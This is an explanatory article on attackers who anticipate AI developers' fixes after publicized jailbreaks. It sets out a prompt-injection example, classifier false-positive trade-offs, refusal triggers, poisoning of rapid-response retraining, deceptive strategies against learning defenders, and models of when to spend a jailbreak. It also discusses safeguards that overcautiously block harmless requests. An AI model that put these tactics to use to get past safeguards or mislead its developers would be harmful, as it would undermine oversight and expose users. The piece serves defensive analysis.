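# Attackers who anticipate how AI defenders will respond to publicized incidents

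## What it means to anticipate a defender's response

The companies that run large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to keep them from helping people build weapons or break into computers, but their safeguards sometimes fail. A failure that becomes known through news coverage, a research disclosure or the company's own report is a publicized incident, and the company usually responds with a fix. Companies tend to fix similar failures in similar ways, so an attacker who knows this could guess the fix before it exists and plan around it.

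### How a request reaches an answer

As one safeguard, developers train models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input a user writes to get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, for example by presenting a forbidden question as fiction. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a file, and the model follows them. The victim is usually the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical attack on an AI agent, a model that can browse, click and send mail on a person's behalf. The attacker sends the user an email that tells the agent to forward tax documents to the attacker's address. When the user later asks for a summary of unread mail, the agent reads the message and sends the documents.

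Because trained refusals fail, developers add safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that check inputs or outputs and block those they judge harmful. In the usual setup, described in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an input filter checks the request first. If the request passes, the model refuses or writes an answer, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. A jailbreak therefore has to get past both filters as well as the model's training, which is harder than getting past the model alone. At least one of the six filters in the study could detect nearly every jailbreak technique tested.

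Deployed systems can have more stages. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-step design in which a probe that takes little compute screens the model's internal activity in every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. A false alarm from the probe only triggers this second check, so Anthropic can let the probe flag exchanges readily. Other checks run after the model has answered. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Anthropic's model Claude rate the safety of each conversation right after responding. The ratings identified 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A check at this stage is too late to block the answer, but Anthropic has used the results to improve its other classifiers.

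### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless input that a classifier blocks, and a false negative is a harmful input that it lets through. The two error rates are calculated from different totals. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines the missed-attack rate as the share of malicious inputs that pass, and the benign pass rate as the share of harmless inputs that pass. The distinction matters because a public chatbot receives far more harmless requests than harmful ones, so blocking a small percentage of the harmless ones can affect many people.

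Many classifiers produce a score, say between 0 and 1, and the developer picks the threshold at which the system blocks. Lowering the threshold blocks more of everything. Suppose that 10,000 requests arrive, of which 100 are harmful, and that the developer compares two settings:

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 | 98 |
| Harmful requests let through (false negatives) | 10 | 2 |
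| Harmless requests blocked (false positives) | 99 | 495 |
| Harmless requests let through | 9,801 | 9,405 |

The lower threshold blocks eight more harmful requests than the higher one, but also 396 more harmless ones. The share of blocked requests that are harmful falls from nearly half (90 of 189) to about one in six (98 of 593).

These figures are invented, but Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured a similar trade-off by placing a classifier in front of a small open model. Without the classifier, the model answered 73.2% of 720 harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of 250 harmless ones. With it, the system answered 2.4% of the harmful prompts and refused 10.8% of the harmless ones. A tiered version blocked only the highest-scoring prompts outright; for mid-range scores, it let the model answer and then checked the answer. This reduced false positives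 to 4.0% but raised the share of harmful prompts answered to 5.6%. The harmless prompts came from a test set designed to detect excessive caution (one asks how best to choke an opponent in judo), so ordinary users would probably see fewer false alarms.

A better classifier can reduce both false positives and missed attacks. Anthropic's two-step system refused only 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic, 87% less than its predecessor, and also resisted attacks better. But that improvement took research and time. A developer in a hurry can always get more protection from an existing classifier by accepting more false positives, and Anthropic does this on purpose. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through, and calls this extra blocking a safety margin. For Claude Fable 5, released in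 June 2026, it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Requests that trigger the classifier go to a less capable model, a step Anthropic calls a fallback. The Hacker News (2026) reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks, so false alarms affected at most that share of sessions.

### From incident to fix to new attack

Fable 5 went through most of the cycle within its first month. Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on June 12, three days after the model's release. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because many weaker models could find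 the same vulnerabilities, but it still retrained a classifier in response. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the retrained classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The publicity that prompts a fix also informs other attackers. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured both effects in Tensor Trust, an online game whose players wrote instructions for a language model guarding an imaginary bank account and tried to talk their way into other players' accounts. Each player could read every attack on their own account. When victims returned within a week of a breach, they changed their defence 78% of the time. After the change, attacks of the same family succeeded 24.5 percentage points less often against that player, relative to other defenders. Within a week, victims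 had also used 10.0% of the attacks that beat them against somebody else, compared with 0.03% of matched attacks that were circulating at the time but had never reached them. Players in a game face no legal risk and need no skill to copy a text, so the 10% figure doesn't show how often real incidents produce imitators. The drop in success after a repair is probably more typical.

An attacker can predict a fix partly from the time pressure on the defender. With its model offline and a government waiting, Anthropic had good reason to choose something it could change within weeks, and a small separate classifier is an obvious candidate.

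Companies also publish their methods. OpenAI has described how it defends Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. An automated attacker searches for prompt injections that work, the company trains a new version of the agent against them, and engineers adjust the monitoring and the standing instructions around it. Attacks that OpenAI observes in the wild can go through the same process. On June 10 an Anthropic spokesperson even told Fortune (2026) which errors to expect, saying that users "may experience more false positives as we refine these classifiers". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the company's reasoning that attackers can probe a safeguard they can see, so keeping it robust means blocking more harmless requests for a while. Both statements concerned the safeguards on AI research, but within three weeks the cybersecurity classifier was also blocking more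 harmless requests.

The retraining follows a recognizable procedure. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the steps for one classifier: rewriting the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, generating new training data from those rules, retraining, and verifying the result. Anthropic was loosening a filter, but the same procedure could be used to tighten one.

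An attacker can therefore predict a fix only in outline, and couldn't learn from these documents exactly where the new boundary will run. Some responses are also hard to foresee. An attacker who expected a retrained classifier in June 2026 would hardly have expected the whole model to become unavailable for more than two weeks first.

### Attackers who react, adapt and anticipate

An anticipating attacker predicts a response that the defender has not yet made and plans around it. A reactive attacker changes method only after seeing a fix. For example, a thief gets into a warehouse through the side door, comes back a week later to find a new lock on it, and tries the skylight instead. An adaptive attacker knows the present defence, or can probe it, and designs the attack against it. This thief studies the alarm first, notices that no sensor covers the skylight, and goes in that way. An anticipating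 thief kicks in the side door and takes nothing, expecting the owner to move the guard there from the loading dock, and has a truck ready for the night when the dock is unguarded.

Adaptive attackers are comparatively easy to study because the defence already exists and a researcher can give them access to it. Xin and colleagues did this with a tool that keeps rewriting a jailbreak until it works. With an output filter in place, 28.4% of attacks succeeded when the tool ignored the filter, and 88.3% succeeded when it counted an attempt as a success only if the output also passed the filter. With no filter, 97.6% succeeded. The adaptive version needed more attempts, but it did not have to predict what the defender would do next.

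Game theorists often model an adaptive attacker with a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker observes it and responds. An attacker who anticipates the defender's response moves first instead, with that response in mind. Even when the defender moves first, the attacker's response can upset the defender's plans. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2026) examines how security teams decide which software flaws to repair first. A team that tests two rules against past attack plans may pick the worse one, because attackers will revise their plans once the rule is in force.

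### Four ways to profit from a predictable response

The simplest opportunity is a narrow fix, which blocks the reported technique but leaves close variants working. An attacker who expects one can prepare the variants in advance and use them while the developer believes the problem is solved. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that a patch for one flaw in ordinary software may similarly reveal a general class of weakness, which attackers can exploit before the vendor has found every instance. The figure of over 99% for Fable 5's new classifier applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, not to its variants.

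Other attackers might want the opposite mistake, overcorrection, in which a change blocks much harmless use along with the reported attack. This suits someone who wants to damage the developer or its customers more than to obtain forbidden help. Security teams are a plausible target. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) argues that increasingly restrictive models already hamper defenders during an incident, while their adversaries work without such limits. An attacker who could provoke a still stricter filter would make this worse, and the damage could last. Anthropic chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, without an attack prompting it, and needed about two months to cut the resulting fallbacks by roughly 85%. If a filter is already too strict, an attacker can exploit it more directly with a refusal trigger, which is text in a file or page that makes an AI system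 reading it decline to continue. An attacker who does only this counts as adaptive, because it requires knowledge of the present defence but no prediction.

A third opportunity lies in the data the developer uses to build the fix. In a method called rapid response, a developer retrains a safety classifier on synthetic variants of a few newly observed jailbreaks. Attackers write those jailbreaks, so they could design them to corrupt the training data, which is known as data poisoning. Retraining on the variants could then multiply the error, and the new classifier might learn to block something harmless or overlook something dangerous.

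Finally, an attacker has to consider timing. A bypass loses most of its value once the developer fixes it, so its owner has to decide whether to use it now or save it for a better target. Published policies make this decision easier because they help an attacker estimate how long a bypass will keep working after it is discovered. For example, Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity gives a technique a higher score if it is already public and a lower one if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The company has also promised to begin deploying mitigations immediately for the most severe class.

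### What would count as evidence of anticipation

A bypass that appears soon after a fix is weak evidence that the attacker anticipated the fix. The same timing could come from a reactive attacker who started work on the day of the fix, or from someone who had been searching independently and happened to succeed that week. The victims in Tensor Trust who reused attacks copied what had worked and didn't need to predict how anyone would respond.

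Better evidence would be a plan the attacker made before the response came, such as a dated message or code that describes what the developer will do and how to exploit it. Without such a record, one can look for a move that benefits the attacker only if the response comes. The thief who kicked in a door and took nothing gained from the risk only if the guard moved. The equivalent for an AI system might be a batch of jailbreak attempts that obtain nothing useful but would cause the next classifier to block some harmless kind of request.

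Holding a second jailbreak in reserve does not by itself show that an attacker anticipated the developer's fix for the first, because a spare is useful whatever the developer does. It is evidence of anticipation only if the attacker chose it because the fix they expected would not block it.

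## Game theory of attackers who mislead a learning defender

Game theorists studied predictable defenders before there were chatbots to protect, mostly by modelling guards and patrols. Their usual model is the Stackelberg security game, in which a defender has too few guards for all the targets and an attacker chooses one target. The defender commits to a coverage probability for each target, the chance that a guard will be there. The attacker learns these probabilities, for instance by watching the site for weeks, but does not know where the guards will be on the day of the attack. The attacker then makes a best response by attacking the target with the highest expected payoff. If a guard covers a target with probability c, and the attacker gains R when an attack succeeds and P when a guard stops it, the expected payoff is (1 − c) × R + c × P. The defender's payoffs need not be the reverse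 of the attacker's. For example, a museum may care most about a painting that no thief could sell.

A fixed schedule fails against such an attacker, who goes where the guard is not. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) give an example with one guard and two targets in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*. A successful attack on either target costs the defender 1. The attacker gains 3 from target A and 1 from target B, and a stopped attack is worth 0 to both sides. If the guard always stands at A, the attacker takes B and the defender loses 1 every time. If the guard covers A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter, both targets are worth 0.75 to the attacker. The model assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor, because the defender could make the preferred target slightly more attractive by guarding it a little less. The attacker therefore chooses A,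 and the defender loses only 0.25 on average. Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service have all used scheduling systems based on such games.

Randomizing works against an adaptive attacker because an attacker who knows the probabilities still can't tell where the guard will be. But the defender has to know what the attacker wants and keep to the chosen probabilities whatever the attacker does.

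### A feint in two rounds

A defender who changes the probabilities after each attack lets the attacker influence them. Suppose a building has two doors. Door A is worth 10 to an attacker who gets through it, door B is worth 4, and a stopped attack is worth nothing. In the first round, one guard covers each door with probability 0.5. After any attack, successful or not, the guard covers the attacked door with probability s in the second round and the other door otherwise. The attacker knows this rule and can attack once per round.

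A feint is an attack meant to draw the guard away from the real target. Here the attacker hits B first, which is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, and then attacks A, which the guard has left with probability s. The second attack is worth 10s, so the feint yields 2 + 10s. An attacker who starts with A expects 5 from the first round, and can then return to A for 10(1 − s) or switch to B for 4s.

| Plan | Expected total if s = 0.6 | Expected total if s = 0.8 |
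|---|---|---|
| B, then A (the feint) | 8 | 10 |
| A, then A again | 9 | 7 |
| A, then B | 7.4 | 8.2 |

The feint is better for the attacker than attacking A twice when 2 + 10s exceeds 15 − 10s, which happens when s is above 0.65. So it is the best plan when s is 0.8, even though the attacker gives up 3 in the first round, but not when s is 0.6. A stronger reaction can give the attacker a reason to feint, but it still helps against an attacker who always returns to the same door. Raising s from 0.6 to 0.8 cuts that attacker's expected total from 9 to 7.

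The attacker's best plan yields at least 8.5 for every value of s. The guard can do better by ignoring the first attack and covering A with probability 5/7 in the second round. Each door is then worth about 2.9 to the attacker in that round, so the attacker gets at most 7.9 over the two rounds and gains nothing from a feint. To calculate this probability, though, the guard has to know that the attacker values the doors at 10 and 4.

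The example also depends on having only one guard, who has to leave one door to cover the other. AI safeguards often don't have this constraint, since a developer can retrain a cybersecurity classifier without weakening the one for biology. This kind of feint works against AI safeguards only where two of them share a limited resource, such as the time of the staff who investigate attacks or the number of false positives that customers will tolerate.

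### Attackers who pretend to want something else

Defenders often do not know the attacker's payoffs, so researchers have designed algorithms that try different coverage probabilities, record which target the attacker chooses each time, and infer the payoffs from those choices. These algorithms rely on the attacker to respond honestly. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), Gan, Xu and colleagues examined what happens when the attacker instead consistently acts as if it had different payoffs.

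In the main example, a ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher raids one of them. Black-market prices vary, so the ranger faces one of two kinds of poacher, each with probability 0.5. A specialist earns nine times as much from a successful raid on area 1 as from one on area 2. A generalist earns the same from both.

| Ranger patrols | Poacher raids | Ranger's payoff | Specialist's payoff | Generalist's payoff |
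|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

A ranger who knew the poacher was a specialist would patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time. The specialist would then have an expected payoff of 0 from either area, and the ranger would average 0.5. Against a known generalist, the ranger would split patrols evenly between the two areas, and both sides would average 0.

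The ranger can try to tell a specialist from a generalist by patrolling area 1 for 60% of the time. An honest specialist then raids area 1, and an honest generalist raids area 2. A specialist who wants to pass for a generalist also raids area 2, and so expects −0.2 in that round instead of 0.6. The ranger, now expecting a generalist, divides the time evenly. The specialist then expects 1 from every later raid on area 1 instead of 0, which soon makes up for the early loss, and the ranger's average falls from 0.5 to 0. The ranger cannot detect the deception, because a real generalist would also have raided area 2.

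Gan, Guo and colleagues proved that in security games, the attacker's best lie normally leads the defender to a maximin strategy, which is the coverage with the best worst case across all the targets the attacker might choose. The attacker can do this by pretending that the game is zero-sum, meaning that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. In the example with targets A and B, the attacker acts as if A were worth 1 instead of 3. The guard then covers each target half the time, the attacker's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.5, and the defender's average loss doubles to 0.5. A defender can compute a maximin strategy from their own payoffs alone, so they gain nothing by learning from this attacker.

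No other lie gets the attacker a better result. The defender can always play the maximin strategy, so they will never accept an outcome that is worse for them than its guarantee. Whichever target the attacker ends up attacking must therefore have enough coverage to give the defender at least that much. There is a maximin strategy that gives each target only this minimum, so no lie can leave the chosen target less protected. If the maximin strategy leaves no target entirely open or fully protected, every optimal lie leads the defender to play it.

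*Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) points out that this result does not extend to all Stackelberg games. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020), Birmpas, Gan and colleagues assumed that the follower, the player who moves second, knows the leader's payoffs and can pretend to have any payoffs. They proved that, in general, such a follower can make the leader learn any outcome that gives the leader at least the maximin value, but no others. The follower can also compute the necessary fake payoffs in polynomial time, so the computation stays manageable as the game grows.

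The follower behaves so that every commitment except the one it wants looks bad for the leader. One example amounts to dividing a sum of 1, where the leader proposes a split and the follower can accept it or take a fallback worth 0.1. An honest follower accepts anything worth at least 0.1, so the leader keeps 0.9. A follower who acts as if the fallback were worth 1 gets the leader to offer the whole sum.

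### Committing to a response policy

These lies work because the defender always plays the strategy that would be best if what it learned were true. Both of the 2019 papers propose that the defender instead commit in advance to a policy, a rule that assigns a strategy to each thing it might learn. The attacker knows the policy when choosing a lie, so the defender designs the policy to account for the possible lies. This is another Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a policy instead of a set of coverage probabilities.

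A small change in the guard's coverage can be enough to make lying worse for the attacker than honesty. In the example with targets A and B, suppose a guard who has learned that both are worth 1 to the attacker covers A 50% of the time and B 49%. A lying attacker then has to attack B to keep up the pretence, and gets about 0.5 instead of the 0.75 he would have got by being honest.

The ranger can use the same trick by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time whenever the poacher seems to be a generalist. A generalist then raids area 2, and a specialist pretending to be one would have to do the same, for an expected payoff of −1/3. An honest specialist expects 0, so specialists do better by being honest. The change lowers the ranger's payoff against real generalists by 0.005 and restores the payoff of 0.5 against specialists. The ranger averages 0.2475 over both kinds of poacher.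 A ranger who believed the lie would average 0, as would one who used the single best strategy for both kinds.

How much a policy helps the defender depends on which lies the attacker can tell. Gan, Guo and colleagues tested policies in randomly generated security games, typically with 100 possible kinds of attacker. They measured how much of the payoff against an honest attacker the defender kept in the worst case. At first, a defender who ignored manipulation lost very little. The researchers then added a zero-sum attacker to each game, which every other kind could benefit from imitating. A defender who ignored manipulation now lost much more, while the best policy sometimes recovered nearly all of the payoff.

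Gan, Xu and colleagues also found small average losses in random games, where a leader who believed every lie usually did almost as well as one facing honest followers. This is partly because some lies help both sides. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower who falsely appears willing to cooperate gets the leader to cooperate, and both end up better off. The losses grew with the number of possible follower types, and the researchers constructed games in which a trusting leader gets almost nothing while a careful one gets 0.5. Random games probably understate the danger to a defender whose opponents mostly want to do harm, since that situation is close to a zero-sum game.

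An efficient algorithm can find the best policy for security games with a finite list of attacker types. But for Stackelberg games in general, even finding a policy reasonably close to the best is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

A more serious limitation is that both papers assume the attacker keeps up the pretence indefinitely. Gan, Guo and colleagues set aside attackers who drop it, arguing that the defender would notice, but the defender might notice too late. Once the ranger has settled on a nearly even split, a specialist who stops pretending and raids area 1 expects a payoff of about 1, despite the policy. The attacker in the two-door example needs only one good attack at A, and someone with a valuable jailbreak may need it to work only once.

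AI companies already publish something like a response policy. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, for example, a jailbreak scores higher once it is public, so someone who wanted a hurried response could try to get one by publishing the jailbreak. Based on the models, one way to test such a scale is to ask what each kind of reporter would gain from misrepresenting a jailbreak.

### Repeated play and several attackers

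In the two-door example, the same person makes both attacks. If someone else might make the second attack, that person might get the benefit of the feint instead. Let q be the probability that the first attacker also makes the second attack. When s is 0.8, the feint is worth 2 + 8q and the best direct plan is worth 5 + 3.2q, so the feint is the better plan only if q is above 0.625. Public AI systems have many attackers, and no single attacker can easily steer a developer who learns from the average of thousands of attempts. Publicity weakens this protection because it lets a single case have a large influence on the developer. Anthropic retrained a classifier in June 2026 after one report from Amazon.

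The same reasoning suggests a defence, which Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) developed in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*. Their attacker is far-sighted and will accept a worse result now to mislead the defender, but also discounts the future. A payoff one round away is worth only a fraction γ of the same payoff today, perhaps because the attacker may not be around to collect it. The defender responds by waiting D rounds before acting on what an attack reveals. If the attacker's payoff in any round is at most 1, everything the attacker could gain from misleading the defender is then worth at most γ^D/(1 − γ) today.

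With γ at 0.9, a delay of 10 rounds still lets the attacker gain up to 3.5 from a feint, which is no protection. A delay of 50 rounds reduces the maximum gain to about 0.05, so the attacker will give up no more than that for a feint. Collecting attacks and learning from them in batches has the same effect. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that a defender in a security game can still learn efficiently this way, with a total loss that grows much more slowly than the number of rounds.

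Delay works badly for jailbreaks, because anyone who has heard of a bypass can use it until it is fixed. Anthropic instead promises immediate mitigations for the most severe class, which is probably the right choice for dangerous jailbreaks. Batching seems more practical for minor bypasses, where a few weeks of exposure would do little harm.

Other researchers have studied defenders who adjust gradually instead of running tests. Many of these defenders use a no-regret algorithm, which guarantees that in the long run they do about as well as if they had always played the single action that was best in hindsight. Yu and Chen (2024) show in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* that a follower who knows the leader's payoffs can still mislead a no-regret leader by choosing responses that make the wrong action look best.

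The manipulator can even earn more than it would by openly committing to a strategy. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, constructed a game in which the best open commitment earns the manipulator 0 per round. The manipulator can instead earn close to 1 per round on average by changing behaviour halfway through, if it faces a common type of learner that favours whichever actions have earned the most so far. The learner can prevent this with a more demanding algorithm, which guarantees that it could not have done better by replacing every use of one action with some other action. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) explains that the manipulator can earn no more against such a learner than an open commitment would bring.

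Most of these results assume an attacker who can work out the best plan. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that this is a strong assumption, even for a manipulator who knows both sides' payoffs and the learner's exact update rule. When the two sides' interests are not strictly opposed, no efficient method can always come within a small fixed loss per round of the best plan, unless the same conjecture in computer science is false. In zero-sum games, the manipulator can easily compute a nearly optimal plan. The hardness result concerns the worst cases. It rules out reliably near-perfect manipulation, but an attacker can still find profitable plans, such as the feint at door B, which takes no algorithm to find.

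A learner can also look for signs of manipulation. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş, 2026) reverses the roles, with a leader deceiving a learning follower. The leader first makes one option rewarding, then changes strategy to make it a bad one once the follower favours it. In simulations, the leader lost points on average in ordinary random games and gained slightly in security games. In a game designed to favour the deception, the leader gained about 55,000 points over 200,000 rounds compared with the standard strategy. But when the follower tested for sudden changes in its rewards, it abandoned the bad option within three rounds and the leader ended up about 500 points behind. Such a test would do much to limit a long deception, but a thief may need fewer than three rounds to succeed.

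### Attackers who make mistakes

Real attackers do not always choose the best option. Quantal response models this by assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones. In its usual form, the probability of choosing an option with expected payoff U is proportional to exp(λU), where λ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. For example, suppose an attacker chooses between two targets worth 3 and 2. If λ is 0, the attacker chooses at random. If λ is 1, the attacker picks the better target 73% of the time, and if λ is 5, more than 99% of the time. As λ grows without limit, the attacker's behavior approaches the best response assumed in the standard game.

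Mistakes make feints harder to recognize. In the first round of the two-door example, A is worth 5 and B is worth 2. An attacker with no plan for the second round and a λ of 0.5 would still hit B 18% of the time, so a guard who sees an attack on B cannot conclude that it was a feint. But a guard who expects mistakes has reason to react less to one odd attack, which also makes feints less profitable.

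In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a defender does when it misjudges how rational the attacker is. Their defender protects a computer network by placing decoys that look like real machines. They compared a plan that assumed a perfectly rational attacker with one that assumed a quantal attacker, who favors better options but doesn't always choose the best. They paired six assumed values of λ, the attacker's degree of rationality, with six true values, on two networks and with two ways of scoring vulnerabilities. The quantal plan did better in all 144 comparisons, even when the defender's estimate of λ was far off.

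The quantal plan's advantage came mainly from ties. On the larger network, the standard plan made five machines equally attractive to the attacker and was based on the assumption that the attacker would choose one that suited the defender. A quantal attacker spreads attacks evenly over all five. With the newer scoring system, this made the standard plan's loss about half a point higher than the expected 77, and the quantal plan's advantage was between 0.03 and 0.49 points. With the older system, the tied machines differed much more in value to the defender, and the standard plan's loss was about 80 instead of the expected 63 or so. The gains of 46% to 175% that the researchers emphasize come from a separate series of tests with other payoffs, so they do not describe the results on the main network.

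The researchers also tested attackers whose mistakes followed a different pattern. A plan built for a λ of 2 beat the standard plan against 12 of 18 attackers and roughly matched it against two. It did slightly worse against the other four, all of whom concentrated on a single best target. Allowing for mistakes therefore seems to be a low-risk precaution. But the game has only one round and the attacker does not learn, so the results do not show how well the plan would work against an attacker who feints.

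### A game model of jailbreaking

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models jailbreaking as a Stackelberg game played over the turns of a conversation. The defender accepts a request, rejects it or redirects the user to something safer, and the attacker sees the reply before writing the next message. A jailbreak is worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and every other ending is worth 0 to both. In this model, a redirection that looks safe can backfire because it keeps the conversation going and gives the attacker something to build on.

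There are far too many possible conversations to search them all, so Han and Zhu's attacker explores them with a method from robot navigation. The attacker repeatedly generates a new prompt, finds the most similar one already tried, and moves from there towards the new one. The defender runs a similar search in advance. It stores prompts that have already worked, simulates likely follow-ups to see which would work, and blocks any new prompt close in meaning to either group.

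On DeepSeek-V3, with 200 queries, this defence reduced the average number of successful jailbreaks from 54.4 to 13.3. Against a stronger attacker, which concentrated on the most promising lines of attack, it reduced the average from 79.0 to 39.4. The effect varied between models. With 100 queries and the stronger attacker, successes fell from 31.0 to 18.0 on Qwen-Plus but only from 33.8 to 27.2 on Llama-3.1-70B.

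The defence includes something like a fix, since each successful jailbreak adds a region of prompts to block. But the fix takes effect within the same run, and only the defender looks ahead, since the simulated attacker never predicts where the next blocked region will be. The game does not represent a developer who retrains a classifier over several weeks, or an attacker who plans around the retraining.

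The payoffs also leave out overcorrection. A defender who rejects every message scores 0, the best possible result, so there is no penalty for blocking harmless requests. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocks that their defence is precise, but they do not report how many harmless requests it would refuse. An attacker who wanted to provoke excessive blocking would have nothing to gain in this game. To include such an attacker, the model would have to penalize the defender for each false positive and add a later stage in which the defender changes the filter in response to earlier attacks.

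## Models of when to use a bypass that will be fixed

An attacker who already has a working bypass may not need a feint, but still has to decide when to use the bypass. Each use gives the defender a chance to notice and fix it. An attack on ordinary software runs on the victim's computer, where an investigator may later find traces and tell the vendor. A jailbreak is more exposed, because the attacker has to send it to the developer's servers, where the developer can store it and run new classifiers on it months later. Even testing whether an old jailbreak still works requires sending it to the developer.

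Waiting is risky too. Somebody else may report the same method, or the developer may block it by accident while fixing something else.

### Stealth and persistence

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled when governments should use the zero-day exploits they collect, which are attacks on software flaws that have no public fix. Their model assigns each exploit two probabilities. Stealth, S, is the chance that an exploit used now will still work in the next period, say a year later. Persistence, P, is the chance that an exploit not used now will still work then.

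The stakes vary from year to year. The owner knows today's stakes and how often each level occurs, but not when a crisis will come. The best policy is to pick a threshold T and use the exploit whenever the stakes, s, reach it. If G(T) is the average gain from a use under this policy, and w is the value today of a gain of 1 next year, the exploit is worth

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

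The first term covers years in which the owner uses the exploit, and the second covers years in which the owner waits. Solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6, and that w is 0.9, P is 0.8 and S is 0.4. An owner who acts on a roll of 3 or more uses the exploit in two-thirds of years and gains an average of 4.5 each time, so the exploit is worth 3/0.52, or about 5.8. Acting every year makes it worth 5.5, and waiting for a 6 makes it worth only 2.9. In this example, setting the threshold too high reduces the exploit's value far more than setting it too low.

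Higher persistence makes it worth waiting for higher stakes. If stealth is always half of persistence, the owner should act at any stakes when persistence is 0.4 or less, but should wait for stakes of at least 4 when persistence is 1. Stealth has the opposite effect, since an owner who can probably use the exploit again has less reason to save it. Rare but very large stakes also favour waiting. If the stakes never change, the owner should use the exploit immediately and keep using it for as long as it lasts. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who use stolen credit card details.

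Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The worm relied on four zero-day exploits, so its persistence was probably low. If each exploit had a 90% chance of lasting another year, the chance of all four lasting would have been only 66%. Its stealth was good. It sped up some centrifuges in short bursts, kept the control panel from showing the change, and escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were high, because a delay was worth most before Iran could enrich enough uranium for a weapon. All three conditions favour early use, and the attackers seem to have used it early. But this only weakly supports the model, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated the worm's stealth and persistence after the event.

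### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

The 2026 blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* applies similar reasoning to jailbreaks. It assumes that the stakes keep rising, rather than rising and falling, because a jailbreak is worth more on a more capable model.

The model has two parameters. The half-life h is the time after which an unused jailbreak has a 50% chance of still working, so the chance that it works after Δ months is 2^(−Δ/h). The doubling time τ is the time in which model capability doubles. Each doubling adds one unit of value, so a jailbreak worth 1 today would be worth 2 after one doubling and 3 after two. The expected value of waiting Δ months is therefore

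U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The derivative of this expression is

U′(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × [1/τ − (ln 2/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)]

The value peaks when the bracket equals zero, at Δ = h/ln 2 − τ. Since h/ln 2 is the jailbreak's average lifetime, the attacker should wait for that lifetime minus one doubling time, or use the jailbreak at once if the result is negative.

For τ, the post uses 4.3 months, an earlier estimate by the evaluation group METR of how fast the length of software tasks that AI can complete is doubling. METR's newer figure is 3.6 months, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. With that figure, the model gives these results:

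| Half-life | Best wait | Chance the jailbreak still works | Expected value, compared with 1 for immediate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1 |
| 4 months | 2.2 months | 69% | 1.10 |
| 6 months | 5.1 months | 56% | 1.34 |
| 12 months | 13.7 months | 45% | 2.18 |

Waiting is better on average whenever the half-life is longer than about 2.5 months, but the advantage is small for the shorter half-lives in this range. With a half-life of 6 months, an attacker who waits for the best moment gains 34% on average but has a 44% chance of getting nothing. A risk-averse attacker might reasonably use the jailbreak now.

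### How long secret flaws last

The result depends heavily on the half-life, and there are few good measurements of it for jailbreaks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes one rough signal, from a website where users voted on whether published jailbreaks worked between early 2023 and 2024. But those jailbreaks were already public, so the votes can't show how long a secret one would last.

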